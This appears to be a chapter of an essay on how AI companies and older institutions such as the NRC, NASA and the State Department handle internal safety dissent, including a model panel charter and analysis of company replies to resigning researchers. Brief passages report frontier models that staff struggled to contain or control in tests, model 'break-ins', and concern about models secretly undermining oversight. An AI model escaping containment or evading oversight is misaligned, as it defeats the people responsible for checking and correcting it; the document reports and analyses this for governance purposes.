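Anthropic had much more money at stake than Coxon did. Nolan reported that it had filed confidentially for a share offering in June and was aiming to list by mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It listed in November. A company in that position has a reason to reassure investors about safety. It may also gain from alarm, if customers conclude that a dangerous model must be a very capable one, or if new rules burden smaller competitors more. Because these motives could explain almost anything Anthropic says, they can't show which of its statements are false.

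A company about to sell shares would describe its safeguards as strong whether they were or not, so the description is very weak evidence that they are (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Safety test results are stronger evidence if outsiders can repeat the test. An admission that a particular safeguard had failed would deserve a good deal of trust, because the company could lose customers by making it. A general admission from Anthropic that AI is dangerous deserves less, because the company has built its reputation on taking the danger seriously.

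Companies that list their shares must also publish a prospectus that discloses the risks to investors. False statements of fact in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so its factual claims deserve more trust than the same claims in an interview. But lawyers usually include every risk they can think of, to protect the company if one occurs. A mention of catastrophe in the risk section is therefore poor evidence that the directors expect one.

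Hubinger and Marks had mixed incentives as well. They presumably stood to gain from a successful listing, and agreeing with a hostile resignation weeks beforehand could have annoyed their managers, so they probably meant what they wrote. But both lead AI safety teams, whose influence and budgets depend on others taking the danger seriously, and worried people are more likely to choose such jobs. Their agreement is good evidence of what safety staff at Anthropic believe, but weaker evidence of what everyone who builds AI believes. Confirmation from someone in sales or finance would have added more.

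They also agreed with less than many readers assumed. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic lacked a plan for superintelligence, but he also wrote that the company was trying its best. He endorsed Coxon's report of what people believe, but not Coxon's verdict that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

Opponents of a slowdown should get the same treatment. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future. Nvidia would lose sales if training slowed, but Coxon's forecasts need better support than he gave them, regardless of Huang's financial interest.

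### Blake Lemoine's claim about LaMDA

In 2022 Google faced a critic whose central claim was narrow enough for reviewers to examine. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in its Responsible AI organisation, had been testing whether LaMDA, a conversational language model, would produce hateful or discriminatory text. He came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had its own feelings and experiences. He took the claim to his managers with transcripts as evidence, and in June he went public through the Washington Post.

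Lemoine was also a priest, and he said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. Dismissing his claim on those personal grounds would have been easy, but it would have been the genetic fallacy, since a belief with a religious origin can still be true. Because his conviction came from his faith, though, it added little to the transcripts, which anyone could read without sharing that faith.

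Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and told him that the evidence didn't support them. Most outside specialists who commented agreed. The transcripts were real, and in them LaMDA wrote fluently about its feelings and its fear of being switched off. But engineers had trained it on human writing and conversation, in which people constantly describe feelings. It would probably have produced such sentences whether or not it had feelings, so they were almost no evidence either way. Lemoine had also asked leading questions, including one that assumed LaMDA was sentient and wanted more people to know it. When a Washington Post reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no.

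The reviewers found the claim unsupported but could not prove it false, because there was no accepted test for sentience in a machine. They could show only that the transcripts failed to establish it. Google had a commercial interest in that answer, and Lemoine had a personal stake in the opposite one. Outsiders could judge the main point without trusting either of them, because they could read the published transcript and knew roughly how such models work. But they had to trust Google about how thorough its review had been, because the company announced the conclusion without publishing the review.

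## Convening a panel to examine a dissent

A company can make a review easier to trust than Google's was by setting the rules before it knows the outcome and giving the dissenter some say in choosing the reviewers. Older institutions have written procedures for such reviews, and their records show where those procedures fail.

### When a manager's answer isn't enough

Most disagreements don't need a panel, which takes experts away from other work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, makes thousands of decisions a year, and staff use its formal dissent procedures about ten times a year or less. A panel is worth convening when the dispute depends on expert judgement, a mistake could do serious harm, and the manager who would normally respond made the disputed decision.

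In the hypothetical biological weapons test, an investigator could determine which version the testers used. A panel should judge whether the shorter check was good enough, because competent people could read the same logs and disagree. The NRC refers allegations of fraud or misconduct to its inspector general instead of a panel, because three engineers are poorly equipped to run a disciplinary inquiry.

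### The NRC's differing professional opinion

In its directive on the subject, the NRC (2023) defines a differing professional opinion as a position that differs from one the agency has already established. Staff who object to a document still in draft use a separate procedure called non-concurrence. A formal opinion goes through five steps, each with a target in business days:

1. **Screening (10 days).** The employee describes the position she disputes, her own view and what could happen if the agency rejects it. She may suggest panel members. A programme manager checks that the dispute is eligible.
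2. **Rapid resolution (10 days).** She may meet the official who will decide the case. If they agree on a solution, she withdraws the filing.
3. **Appointment (10 days).** The panel normally has three members, including one from her list if she supplied one. The chair usually comes from another office. Members should have no authority over her and, where possible, no part in the disputed position.
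4. **Review (75 days).** The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks her to agree to it. It then interviews people, reads records and reports.
5. **Decision (30 days).** A senior official accepts or rejects her view and gives reasons.

The steps add up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks. She then has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director, who has a target of 77 to answer. (Appeals from a few offices go to the commissioners.)

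The summary of issues is probably the procedure's best idea, because it makes it harder for a panel to replace the dissenter's question with an easier one. The directive also tells panels to ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. She can prepare her case during working hours, and a manager can file it for her if she wants confidentiality.

The last step is the weakest, because the panel's report doesn't bind anyone and the official who decides normally runs the office that produced the disputed position. An appeal goes to a more senior official, who doesn't have to convene a new panel. Only current employees can appeal, so an AI company that copied the rule would shut out a researcher as soon as she resigned.

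Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of NRC staff who had formally objected to a decision. Three-quarters of those surveyed reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views. Aggrieved staff may have been more likely to respond, and a poor review can have other causes, but the inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about reviews. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the agency, cites surveys in which only 15% of staff would have used a differing professional opinion to raise a safety concern.

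The NRC has studied these problems repeatedly. Renee Pedersen, who managed the programme for years, wrote a 100-page internal study of reprisals that circulated in January 2018 (Lochbaum, 2018, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). That November, an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), collected more than 400 concerns about the two dissent procedures. The tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness but could not be used to test the others.

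In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut its target for handling a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff now rank each dispute by its importance for safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with it, and work on it full time. Two pilots averaged 7.5 days, but both were non-concurrences, which had previously taken 59 days, rather than differing professional opinions. Two cases are too few to show that a panel can examine a difficult question within the new target.

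### NASA and the State Department

Neither NASA nor the State Department gives dissenters a standing right to a panel. NASA built its dissent procedure after losing two space shuttles and their crews. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could stop the seals in Challenger's booster rockets from working. In 2003 engineers failed to get images of Columbia's damaged wing while the crew was still in orbit.

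Under NASA's project management rules, someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. If she files, the two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on, each position and its reasons, and their recommendations. This document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. She receives the managers' decision in writing, and it is added to the project's records. She can keep appealing, up to NASA's Administrator. In an emergency, the two sides can present the case orally and document it later.

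Writing the account together is an easy way to find out what the dispute is about, and an AI company could do this even for disputes that never reach a panel. However, every manager up the line may be under the same pressure to launch. To guard against this, NASA has a separate chain of engineering, safety and medical officials, called technical authorities, whose funding doesn't come from the project they check. Harrison found that NASA also had an ombudsman and allowed anonymous dissent, but that it measured the procedure's performance only through questions in staff surveys.

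The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could challenge foreign policy without going through their ambassador. Messages go to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house strategists. Under longstanding rules in the department's manual, the staff are to acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The channel covers policy, not personnel complaints, and the manual forbids reprisals.

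In 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dacca, used the State Department's Dissent Channel to condemn his government's silence about massacres in what is now Bangladesh. The policy didn't change, and Blood lost his post. In July 2021 about two dozen diplomats warned through the channel that the Afghan government could collapse quickly. Congress spent much of 2023 trying to see their cable, which the department at first withheld, arguing that diplomats would stop writing candidly if others could read their dissents. That concern is fair, but outsiders who can't read the department's replies can't tell whether they answer the dissenters' arguments, and the people who draft the replies work for the official whose policy is in dispute.

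| | NRC | NASA | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the dissent | A panel, usually of three | The next level of management | The Secretary's policy staff |
| Dissenter's influence | Suggests a panel member; comments on the issues | Helps write the account of the dispute | Writes the message |
| Target | 11–21 business days since March 2026; 135 before | Promptly, with no fixed number | Normally 30–60 working days |
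| Appeal | One | Up to the Administrator | No formal appeal |
| Publication | If the dissenter asks and managers approve | Internal project record | Not normally |

### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck spent five years as the NRC's lead inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast owned by Pacific Gas and Electric. In 2008 scientists discovered a fault offshore, the Shoreline fault. According to a 2011 memo by the plant's inspectors, the company's later studies predicted that the Shoreline and two other nearby faults could produce peak shaking 1.5 to 1.7 times as strong as the "safe shutdown earthquake" in the plant's licence.

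The NRC replied that engineers had already evaluated the plant for a stronger earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri. Peck (2014), in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*, gives the peak acceleration as 0.75 times that of gravity for the Hosgri earthquake and 0.4 times for the earthquake in the plant's licence. He thought the comparison was misleading because the Hosgri analysis used more generous assumptions. For instance, it assumed 4% damping in the reactor's coolant loop instead of 1%, so the structure would absorb much more of the shaking. As a result, the calculated stress on some equipment was lower for the larger earthquake than for the smaller one. Peck argued that the licence required the stricter method, and that the plant should close until it met its licence or the NRC amended the licence.

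Peck had already tried a non-concurrence in 2012 when he filed his differing professional opinion on 19 July 2013. The files in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* show that after six weeks without a panel, he wrote that he had begun to think his filing was lost. He then objected to a proposed panel member who worked in the same division as the NRC position's main author. The agency chose a replacement from the same division. Peck pointed this out but accepted the panel, provided that the main author had no part in the review.

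The panel was in place by 3 September. At the time, the agency aimed to decide within 120 calendar days of accepting a dissent, which made the target date 29 November. It granted four extensions, citing a government shutdown, staff leave, an illness, delays in getting information from the company and the complexity of the issue. The decision came on 29 May 2014, after 302 days. Peck appealed on 23 June, and the executive director, Mark Satorius, rejected the appeal on 9 September.

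The panel found that the licence needed no amendment, because shaking from the Shoreline fault stayed within levels the NRC had already evaluated. But it credited Peck with exposing ambiguities in the licence and found that the agency lacked formal guidance for dealing with new information about natural hazards, according to New Times' *Solid Ground*. Satorius wrote that Peck had "narrowly defined the licensing basis" by leaving out the Hosgri evaluation, New Times reported.

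Peck told the newspaper that the reviewers "didn't address the issues". Five days after the rejection became public, he wrote that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. He may have meant both, since the reviewers could have studied his argument at length and still missed its point. An outside engineer writing in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* had little doubt that Peck was right.

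In testimony to the Senate, Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014), another critic of the agency, complained that the NRC had delayed acting on the dissent for a year and rejected it only after the Associated Press revealed it. The complaint about delay is fair, but *Regulators Reject Call for Nuke Plant Shutdown* (Blood, 2014) dates the first rejection to May and the press story to August. The appeal took 77 days against a target of at most 80, so the story probably didn't force the decision. It did speed up publication. Emails released by the NRC show staff preparing the file for publication before Satorius had decided, which they normally wouldn't do. Peck could publish the file, publish it without his name or keep it internal. He chose to publish, and the file came out the next day with his filing, the panel's report, both decisions and his appeal.

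### Losing on substance

A dissenter can be treated properly even if the decision stands. Many dissents will fail, because most decisions that competent people have checked are at least defensible. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC should keep its dissent procedures even if those procedures never changed a decision, since staff would still get a formal answer.

The answer to a dissent has to address the dissenter's argument and come from someone who isn't defending their own work. On appeal, Peck got an answer that addressed his argument. The official who made the initial decision, however, ran the office whose position Peck was disputing. Peck also waited six months longer than the rules intended while the reactors kept running. But he influenced the choice of panel, and anyone can now read both his case and the agency's and disagree with the result.

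A cleaner example is NASA's 2006 decision to launch the shuttle Discovery. Its chief engineer and head of safety both opposed the launch because foam from the fuel tank might damage the shuttle. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them, overruled them and explained his reasons in public. Neither appealed, partly because the crew could have taken shelter on the space station. Discovery landed safely, but that doesn't show that the two men were wrong, since a flight with a 1% chance of disaster lands safely 99 times in 100.

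### Which AI bodies could do this now

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is best placed to convene a panel, because it can hold back a model while the panel works. But if the dissent concerns a release the committee allowed, its members would be judging their own decision, so it should appoint panels instead of acting as one.

OpenAI has commissioned an outside review before. After Sam Altman returned as chief executive, its directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine why the previous board had removed him. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 the company published a summary of their conclusion that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It didn't publish a full report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning the way they can in Peck's case.

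The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Under the design Anthropic announced in 2023, they hold special shares that let them elect some of the directors, eventually a majority, though a large enough majority of other shareholders could change the arrangement without their consent. This power to elect directors gives the Trust influence over a board that ignores a serious dissent. But it doesn't let the Trust inspect the company's files or delay a model, so the Trust would need the company's written agreement to run a review.

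Anthropic's process for reporting breaches of its scaling policy is narrower. It can establish whether the company did what it promised, but it doesn't address a researcher's objection that the promise itself is too weak. The company has disclosed lapses of its own, including a set of evaluations that it finished three days late in the policy's first year. This candour is useful, but the disclosures didn't require anyone to overrule a manager.

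Outside evaluators have the right skills, as METR and Redwood Research showed in their report on the Hugging Face break-in. But they depend on companies for access, so a panel shouldn't consist entirely of people whose next project needs the company's approval. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also employ people who could judge a technical dispute. They mostly test models by agreement with the developers, though, and have no established procedure for hearing a developer's staff, so they could lend a member to a panel more easily than convene one.

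None of these bodies appears to have published a full review of any employee's dissent, including that of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026.

### Choosing the rules

Critics of such panels usually worry that management will control them. On a panel of three, the dissenter's nominee can be outvoted every time, so the panel needs other safeguards. The board's safety committee should choose the chair, management should choose only one member, and any member should be able to publish a minority opinion. All three should declare any relevant shareholdings and friendships, and any past work on the question. The dissenter's nominee may be sympathetic to her, but shouldn't have helped write the complaint.

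The panel must be able to read the same test logs and messages as the people who made the decision, and to question staff without their managers present. A former employee will have lost her access, so the company should let her inspect the records used against her, under the confidentiality agreement she already signed. Attack methods and trade secrets belong in a restricted annex, but secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the panel's reasoning. The NRC's directive likewise provides for redacted public files.

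The panel should show both sides the factual part of its draft so that they can correct a wrong date or point to a missing document. Nobody in management should see it before the dissenter does. The panel should not share its conclusions until it has finished, because otherwise the last week will turn into a negotiation over them.

Companies can't wait 27 weeks for a review. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which wants faster nuclear licensing, recommended matching the effort to the importance of the issue and letting people settle disputes early. An AI company could allow 10 business days for a dispute over a pending release and 30 for anything else. Suppose a 10-day delay costs $50 million, one in ten dissents that reach a panel is right, the panel recognises half of those, and releasing the flawed model would do $2 billion of damage. The review then prevents $100 million of expected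 damage, twice the cost of the delay. Much of that damage would fall on the public, and a manager counting only the company's losses might still refuse to wait, so the board's committee should make the decision.

If an institution sorts disputes by importance, a manager could label an awkward dispute as minor. The dissenter should be able to challenge that label immediately.

For each agreed question, the panel should say specifically whether the evidence supports the dissenter, supports the company or doesn't settle the matter, and what would change its mind. The report can be advisory if anyone who rejects it must explain why in writing. Harrison found such a rule at the Food and Drug Administration, where survey results had improved after the agency made differing opinions more visible.

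The remaining worry is that people will keep reopening the same issues. The NRC limits this by refusing to reconsider an issue that the same person has already raised unless there is significant new information. A good record also makes repeated challenges easier to answer. When petitioners raised earthquake risk at Diablo Canyon again in 2024, an NRC review board could rely on a detailed 2016 review in rejecting some of their claims. But "significant" leaves a lot of room for judgment, so someone other than the original decision-maker should decide whether new information qualifies.

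### Model terms of reference

A company could adopt the following before it has a dispute, and fill in the names and the questions when one arises.

> The panel will answer the questions in Schedule A, which the dissenter and the company have both had five days to amend. If they can't agree, Schedule A will include both versions. The board's safety committee appoints the chair, and the dissenter and management each name one member. No member may have made the disputed decision or report to anyone who did. A former employee has the same rights as a current one, and the panel will not consider the dissenter's motives. The panel may read any relevant record and interview any member of staff in private, and the company will preserve all relevant records from today. If the dispute concerns a pending release, the company will not proceed until the safety committee has read the panel's report, unless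 the committee publishes its reasons for going ahead. The panel reports within 10 business days for a pending release and 30 otherwise. The committee may extend this deadline once and must tell the dissenter why. The dissenter and management receive the factual section at the same time and have two days to correct it. The panel answers every question, gives its reasons and states how confident it is, and members may add separate opinions. The safety committee accepts or rejects each finding in writing within five business days. Within 15 business days, either side may ask the full board to correct an error of fact or procedure, and directors who took part in the decision do not vote. The company publishes the questions, report, decision and any appeal within 10 business days of closing the case. It may redact only trade secrets, security-sensitive details, personal data and anything the law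 protects, and the dissenter may have her name removed. The company will not penalise anyone for taking part in good faith, and the safety committee will check the pay, duties and share-sale rights of the dissenter and witnesses after 12 months. The company will reconsider a settled question if the panel's chair decides that significant new evidence has appeared.

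## Replying in public

A panel needs at least ten working days to check a critic's claims, but reporters ask for comment within hours of a resignation, so the first public reply usually goes out before anyone has checked them. Companies have responded by saying nothing, praising their own safeguards, agreeing with part of the criticism, disputing it point by point, attacking the critic or changing the policy.

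### OpenAI's answer to Jan Leike

Leike explained his resignation in a thread on 17 May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved his team and was folding the team's work into its wider research.

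Sam Altman replied on X within hours that he was very sad to see Leike go, that "he's right we have a lot more to do", and that a longer post would follow in the next couple of days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted it on 18 May, signed by both men. They thanked Leike and defended the company's record, saying it had called early for international governance of AI, worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and adopted its Preparedness Framework. They added that nobody had a proven playbook for building human-level AI, and that OpenAI would learn from careful testing and watching how people used its models.

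They didn't mention his complaint about computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so it could have said in one sentence how much the team had received so far. Instead, Fortune reported on 21 May that, according to its sources, the team had never received anything close to that share.

On 28 May OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety practices. Altman was one of its first members but left it that September. The committee can now delay a release, so it may have been the most useful result of that month's events. Leike's influence on its creation is hard to judge because the scandal over exit agreements broke on the same day as his thread. Creating the committee also didn't show whether OpenAI had kept its promise to his team.

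### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma published his letter to Anthropic colleagues on 9 February 2026. Most of it was about the state of the world and his plans, which included studying poetry. He came closest to criticising the company when he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to act on their values, and that Anthropic's staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research, and noted that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

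That was a fair correction, since a reader could easily take the leader of a research team for the company's safety chief. But Sharma hadn't claimed to be the safety chief, and his rank had no bearing on whether the pressure was real. Anthropic could have asked him for an example and offered to answer it. The same month, as The Next Web noted, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Sharma had that decision in mind.

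Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times on 11 February. She worried that a company dependent on advertising would be tempted to exploit what people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, though she didn't object to advertising as such. She suggested alternatives, including an independent body with binding power over how OpenAI uses conversations.

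In January, OpenAI had published advertising principles promising that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see people's conversations, and that the company would not sell them users' data. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules. She doubted that later ones would, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to break them. Repeating the principles could not answer that objection, however sincerely OpenAI meant them. A useful reply would have explained what would stop a future chief executive from dropping the principles, or why OpenAI rejected the independent body Hitzig proposed. The company went ahead with the advertisements.

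### The first four days after Coxon's thread

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the evening of 8 September 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to requests for comment, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Anthropic gave its first statement to CNN about a day later. It said it had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and that its models had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. It also said that it was the first developer to publish a responsible scaling policy, and that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together, as Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026) reported.

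The blogger paddo dismissed the part about safeguards as boilerplate. That part didn't answer Coxon, who hadn't said the safeguards were weaker than anyone else's. The line about pacing was better, because Coxon had called for something similar. Anthropic had also recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". It could have replied directly to the charge of racing by listing the times it had done so.

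A day is a short delay if the company spends it checking facts. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for marketing staff, warns that even a brief delay lets other people frame the story, and suggests approving general statements in advance. Such a statement lets the company reply right away, but it can't include findings about the specific claims. A company that needs time would do better to list the claims it is checking and say when it will report back.

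OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo, although Coxon had accused it as well and had worked there far longer. Altman's first substantial public response came on 12 September and was addressed to Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, who had published an essay that morning calling for slower progress. Altman wrote that he agreed, that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", and that his company would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. This was a real commitment, though the agreements OpenAI signed in November fell short of it. He did not answer Coxon's comparison of the two companies, including the claim that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes.

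### "I agree with Jacob"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Amodei may well have started the essay before Coxon's thread, since it is about 3,800 words long and appeared less than four days after the thread.

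In an interview after the essay, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei about the danger of extinction, and Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The long extracts in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* suggest a narrower agreement. Amodei said there was "some chance" of things going wrong but that it was "not all that high", and he declined to give a figure because the outcome depends on what companies and governments choose to do. He had previously put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. He may have become more hopeful, or he may have been choosing his words for television, as Coxon had accused executives of doing.

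Amodei also told Cooper that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the industry as a whole. That fairly summarises some of Coxon's interviews, such as the one in which he told NBC that he had no reason to doubt Amodei's principles. But Coxon's thread began by saying that neither company was acting responsibly. By answering the milder criticism, Amodei avoided saying whether he thought Anthropic was acting responsibly.

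### Candour, or the same policy

Amodei may have been candid. With a share offering weeks away, he said on television that his product could endanger humanity and invited outsiders in to watch the company build it. The day after the essay appeared, paddo argued instead that Amodei had agreed with Coxon about the problem but kept his company's policy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban and objected to a private company making such decisions. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Anthropic would still choose its own speed. In paddo's view, agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a wider range of reactions, from people who thought the essay was marketing for the share offering to people who thought pacing was nowhere near enough.

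These readings are compatible, since someone can sincerely fear a danger and still think that stopping would make it worse. Amodei's reason for continuing is that authoritarian states might otherwise build the most powerful AI first. Anthropic's later actions are better evidence than his tone. In September he told CBS News that slowing down didn't mean Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), he announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. By then, Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

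So paddo's "changed nothing" was premature, but Anthropic still hasn't adopted the policy Coxon most wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. He also proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, which moves some way towards Coxon's position on who should decide. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz identified the main gap in the argument, which is that Amodei asserts that careful companies can make the risks very small but hardly argues for it. Coxon left because he doubted that they could, at least while companies are racing.

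### The Axios report

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some staff thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

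OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's answer was more informative because the company conceded a point against its own interest. A developer that doesn't concede this can reassure people by promising not to release a dangerous model, while its staff and agents keep using it. Neither company addressed the factual claim about control. They could have said how many containment failures they had recorded since the summer and whether an outside evaluator had seen the results, without describing how any model got out.

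Anthropic paused releases six days later. The company had probably been discussing such a large decision for longer, so the report may have affected only the timing of the announcement. The pause also doesn't address the danger Anthropic had pointed out, since the company still uses the models internally.

### Rebutting the claims or attacking the critic

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote the most detailed reply to a critic by any head of an AI company, though the critic, Nathan Calvin, had never worked at Anthropic. In October 2026 Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, listed nine things that made him doubt the company, including its $500 billion in computing deals and its abandoned commitments to slow down. He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. The company later walked the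 letter back. In his reply, Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting SB 53, and then disputed parts of Calvin's list.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, didn't agree with all of Amodei's reply but thought it "amazingly great" that he had replied with substance. He also suspected that circumstances had forced some of the decisions Amodei took credit for. The list of good deeds is the weaker part of such a reply, because backing a state law doesn't explain why a company dropped a promise. The item-by-item part is more useful because it shows readers which criticisms the company disputes and which it leaves alone. It also takes much longer to write, and every specific statement can turn out to be wrong, which is probably why companies seldom attempt it.

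Meta took the opposite approach in March 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams published her memoir. The company called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations, and said it had dismissed her eight years earlier for "poor performance and toxic behavior". Despite Meta's statement and the order barring her from disparaging the company, the book sold about 60,000 copies in its first week in the United States, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Interest in the book would have been high anyway, but Meta's attack clearly didn't reduce it and gave readers no way to judge her accusations.

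Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have attacked Coxon's motives in an official statement. Doing so would have been unwise, since he had given up shares. ContentGrip advises companies to respond to the claim without attacking the person, because accusations about motive often prompt critics to disclose this kind of sacrifice.

### Letting staff speak for themselves

The most informative replies to Coxon came from colleagues writing in a personal capacity. Evan Hubinger's agreement got most of the attention, but he also posted a second message saying that current models pose little risk. He was worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, which he thought was happening faster than expected. Many readers would have taken this distinction for an excuse if a company spokesman had made it, but they could believe Hubinger because he had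 just said that his employer had no plan for the later danger.

His posts also broke less with company policy than the headlines implied. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* points out that Anthropic had said in March 2023 that making powerful AI reliably safe was an unsolved problem and that its research might fail. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 rated the danger from the models it covered as low, partly because they probably weren't capable enough to secretly undermine human oversight. That rating is consistent with fearing the more capable models that come after them.

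This openness has disadvantages for the company. ContentGrip considers colleagues who publicly agree with a critic a bigger problem than the critic, because the company can no longer present the complaint as one person's view. Journalists may also report a personal guess as an official forecast. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% appeared around the world next to his employer's name a few weeks before the company sold shares. In an American court, what an employee says about her own area of work can count as evidence against her employer, and a disclaimer that she speaks only for herself may not prevent this.

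A company should probably accept these drawbacks, at least if it wants people to believe its staff when they defend it. It can ask staff to protect confidential information and to make clear that they aren't speaking for the company. It shouldn't require them to get posts approved in advance or ask them to post in its support. If managers encourage only the staff who disagree with the critic, even a large number of reassuring posts will be weak evidence of what staff think, because staff know what their managers want.

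### What the law lets a company say

Companies often say that they can't comment for legal reasons. Sometimes this is true, but the restrictions are narrower than a blanket refusal suggests.

Privacy law mainly protects information about people, so it doesn't prevent a company from discussing a safety test when it replies to a former researcher. California's constitution gives employees a right to privacy even against private employers, and European data protection law is stricter. The company can usually confirm the researcher's job title and dates of employment, but it should keep her medical history, performance reviews and colleagues' complaints about her out of a public reply. It can ask her for written permission to publish anything else that matters to the dispute, and if she refuses, it can say so.

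Litigation is a better reason for caution. A false statement about a former employee may be defamatory, and exposing a whistleblower can be unlawful. Halliburton, the oil services company, told an accountant's colleagues that he was the source of allegations the SEC was investigating, and in 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a finding of illegal retaliation. Lawyers also worry that an admission will help people sue. But the federal rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, because otherwise people might be afraid to fix things. It is therefore safer for a company that fears a lawsuit to announce that it has changed a test than to say the old test was careless.

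Securities law matters most before a share offering. A company about to sell shares may not promote them outside its official prospectus, and if it does, buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company listed, and Google responded by adding the whole interview to its prospectus. Salesforce delayed its listing that year after its chief executive appeared in a long newspaper profile. Anthropic had already filed for its offering when Coxon resigned, so these rules applied to it. They didn't require silence about safety, since Amodei published an essay and gave television interviews within the week.

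The company's reply must also match its prospectus. Anthropic's listed risk factors included the end of humanity, Fortune reported in October, so the company would have struggled to call Coxon's fears absurd. Unfortunately, securities law also encourages vague replies. Courts usually treat a vague boast as salesmanship that no sensible investor relies on, which makes it legally safer than a specific claim. A lawyer will therefore prefer "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" to a statement of which test the company ran and when.

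### A test for a reply

A reader can judge any reply with five questions. The table applies them to the joint post about Leike and to Amodei's essay and CNN interview.

| Question | Altman and Brockman on Leike, May 2024 | Amodei on Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company name the claim? | No; they refer to questions raised by his departure | Partly; he discusses the danger but softens the charge against Anthropic |
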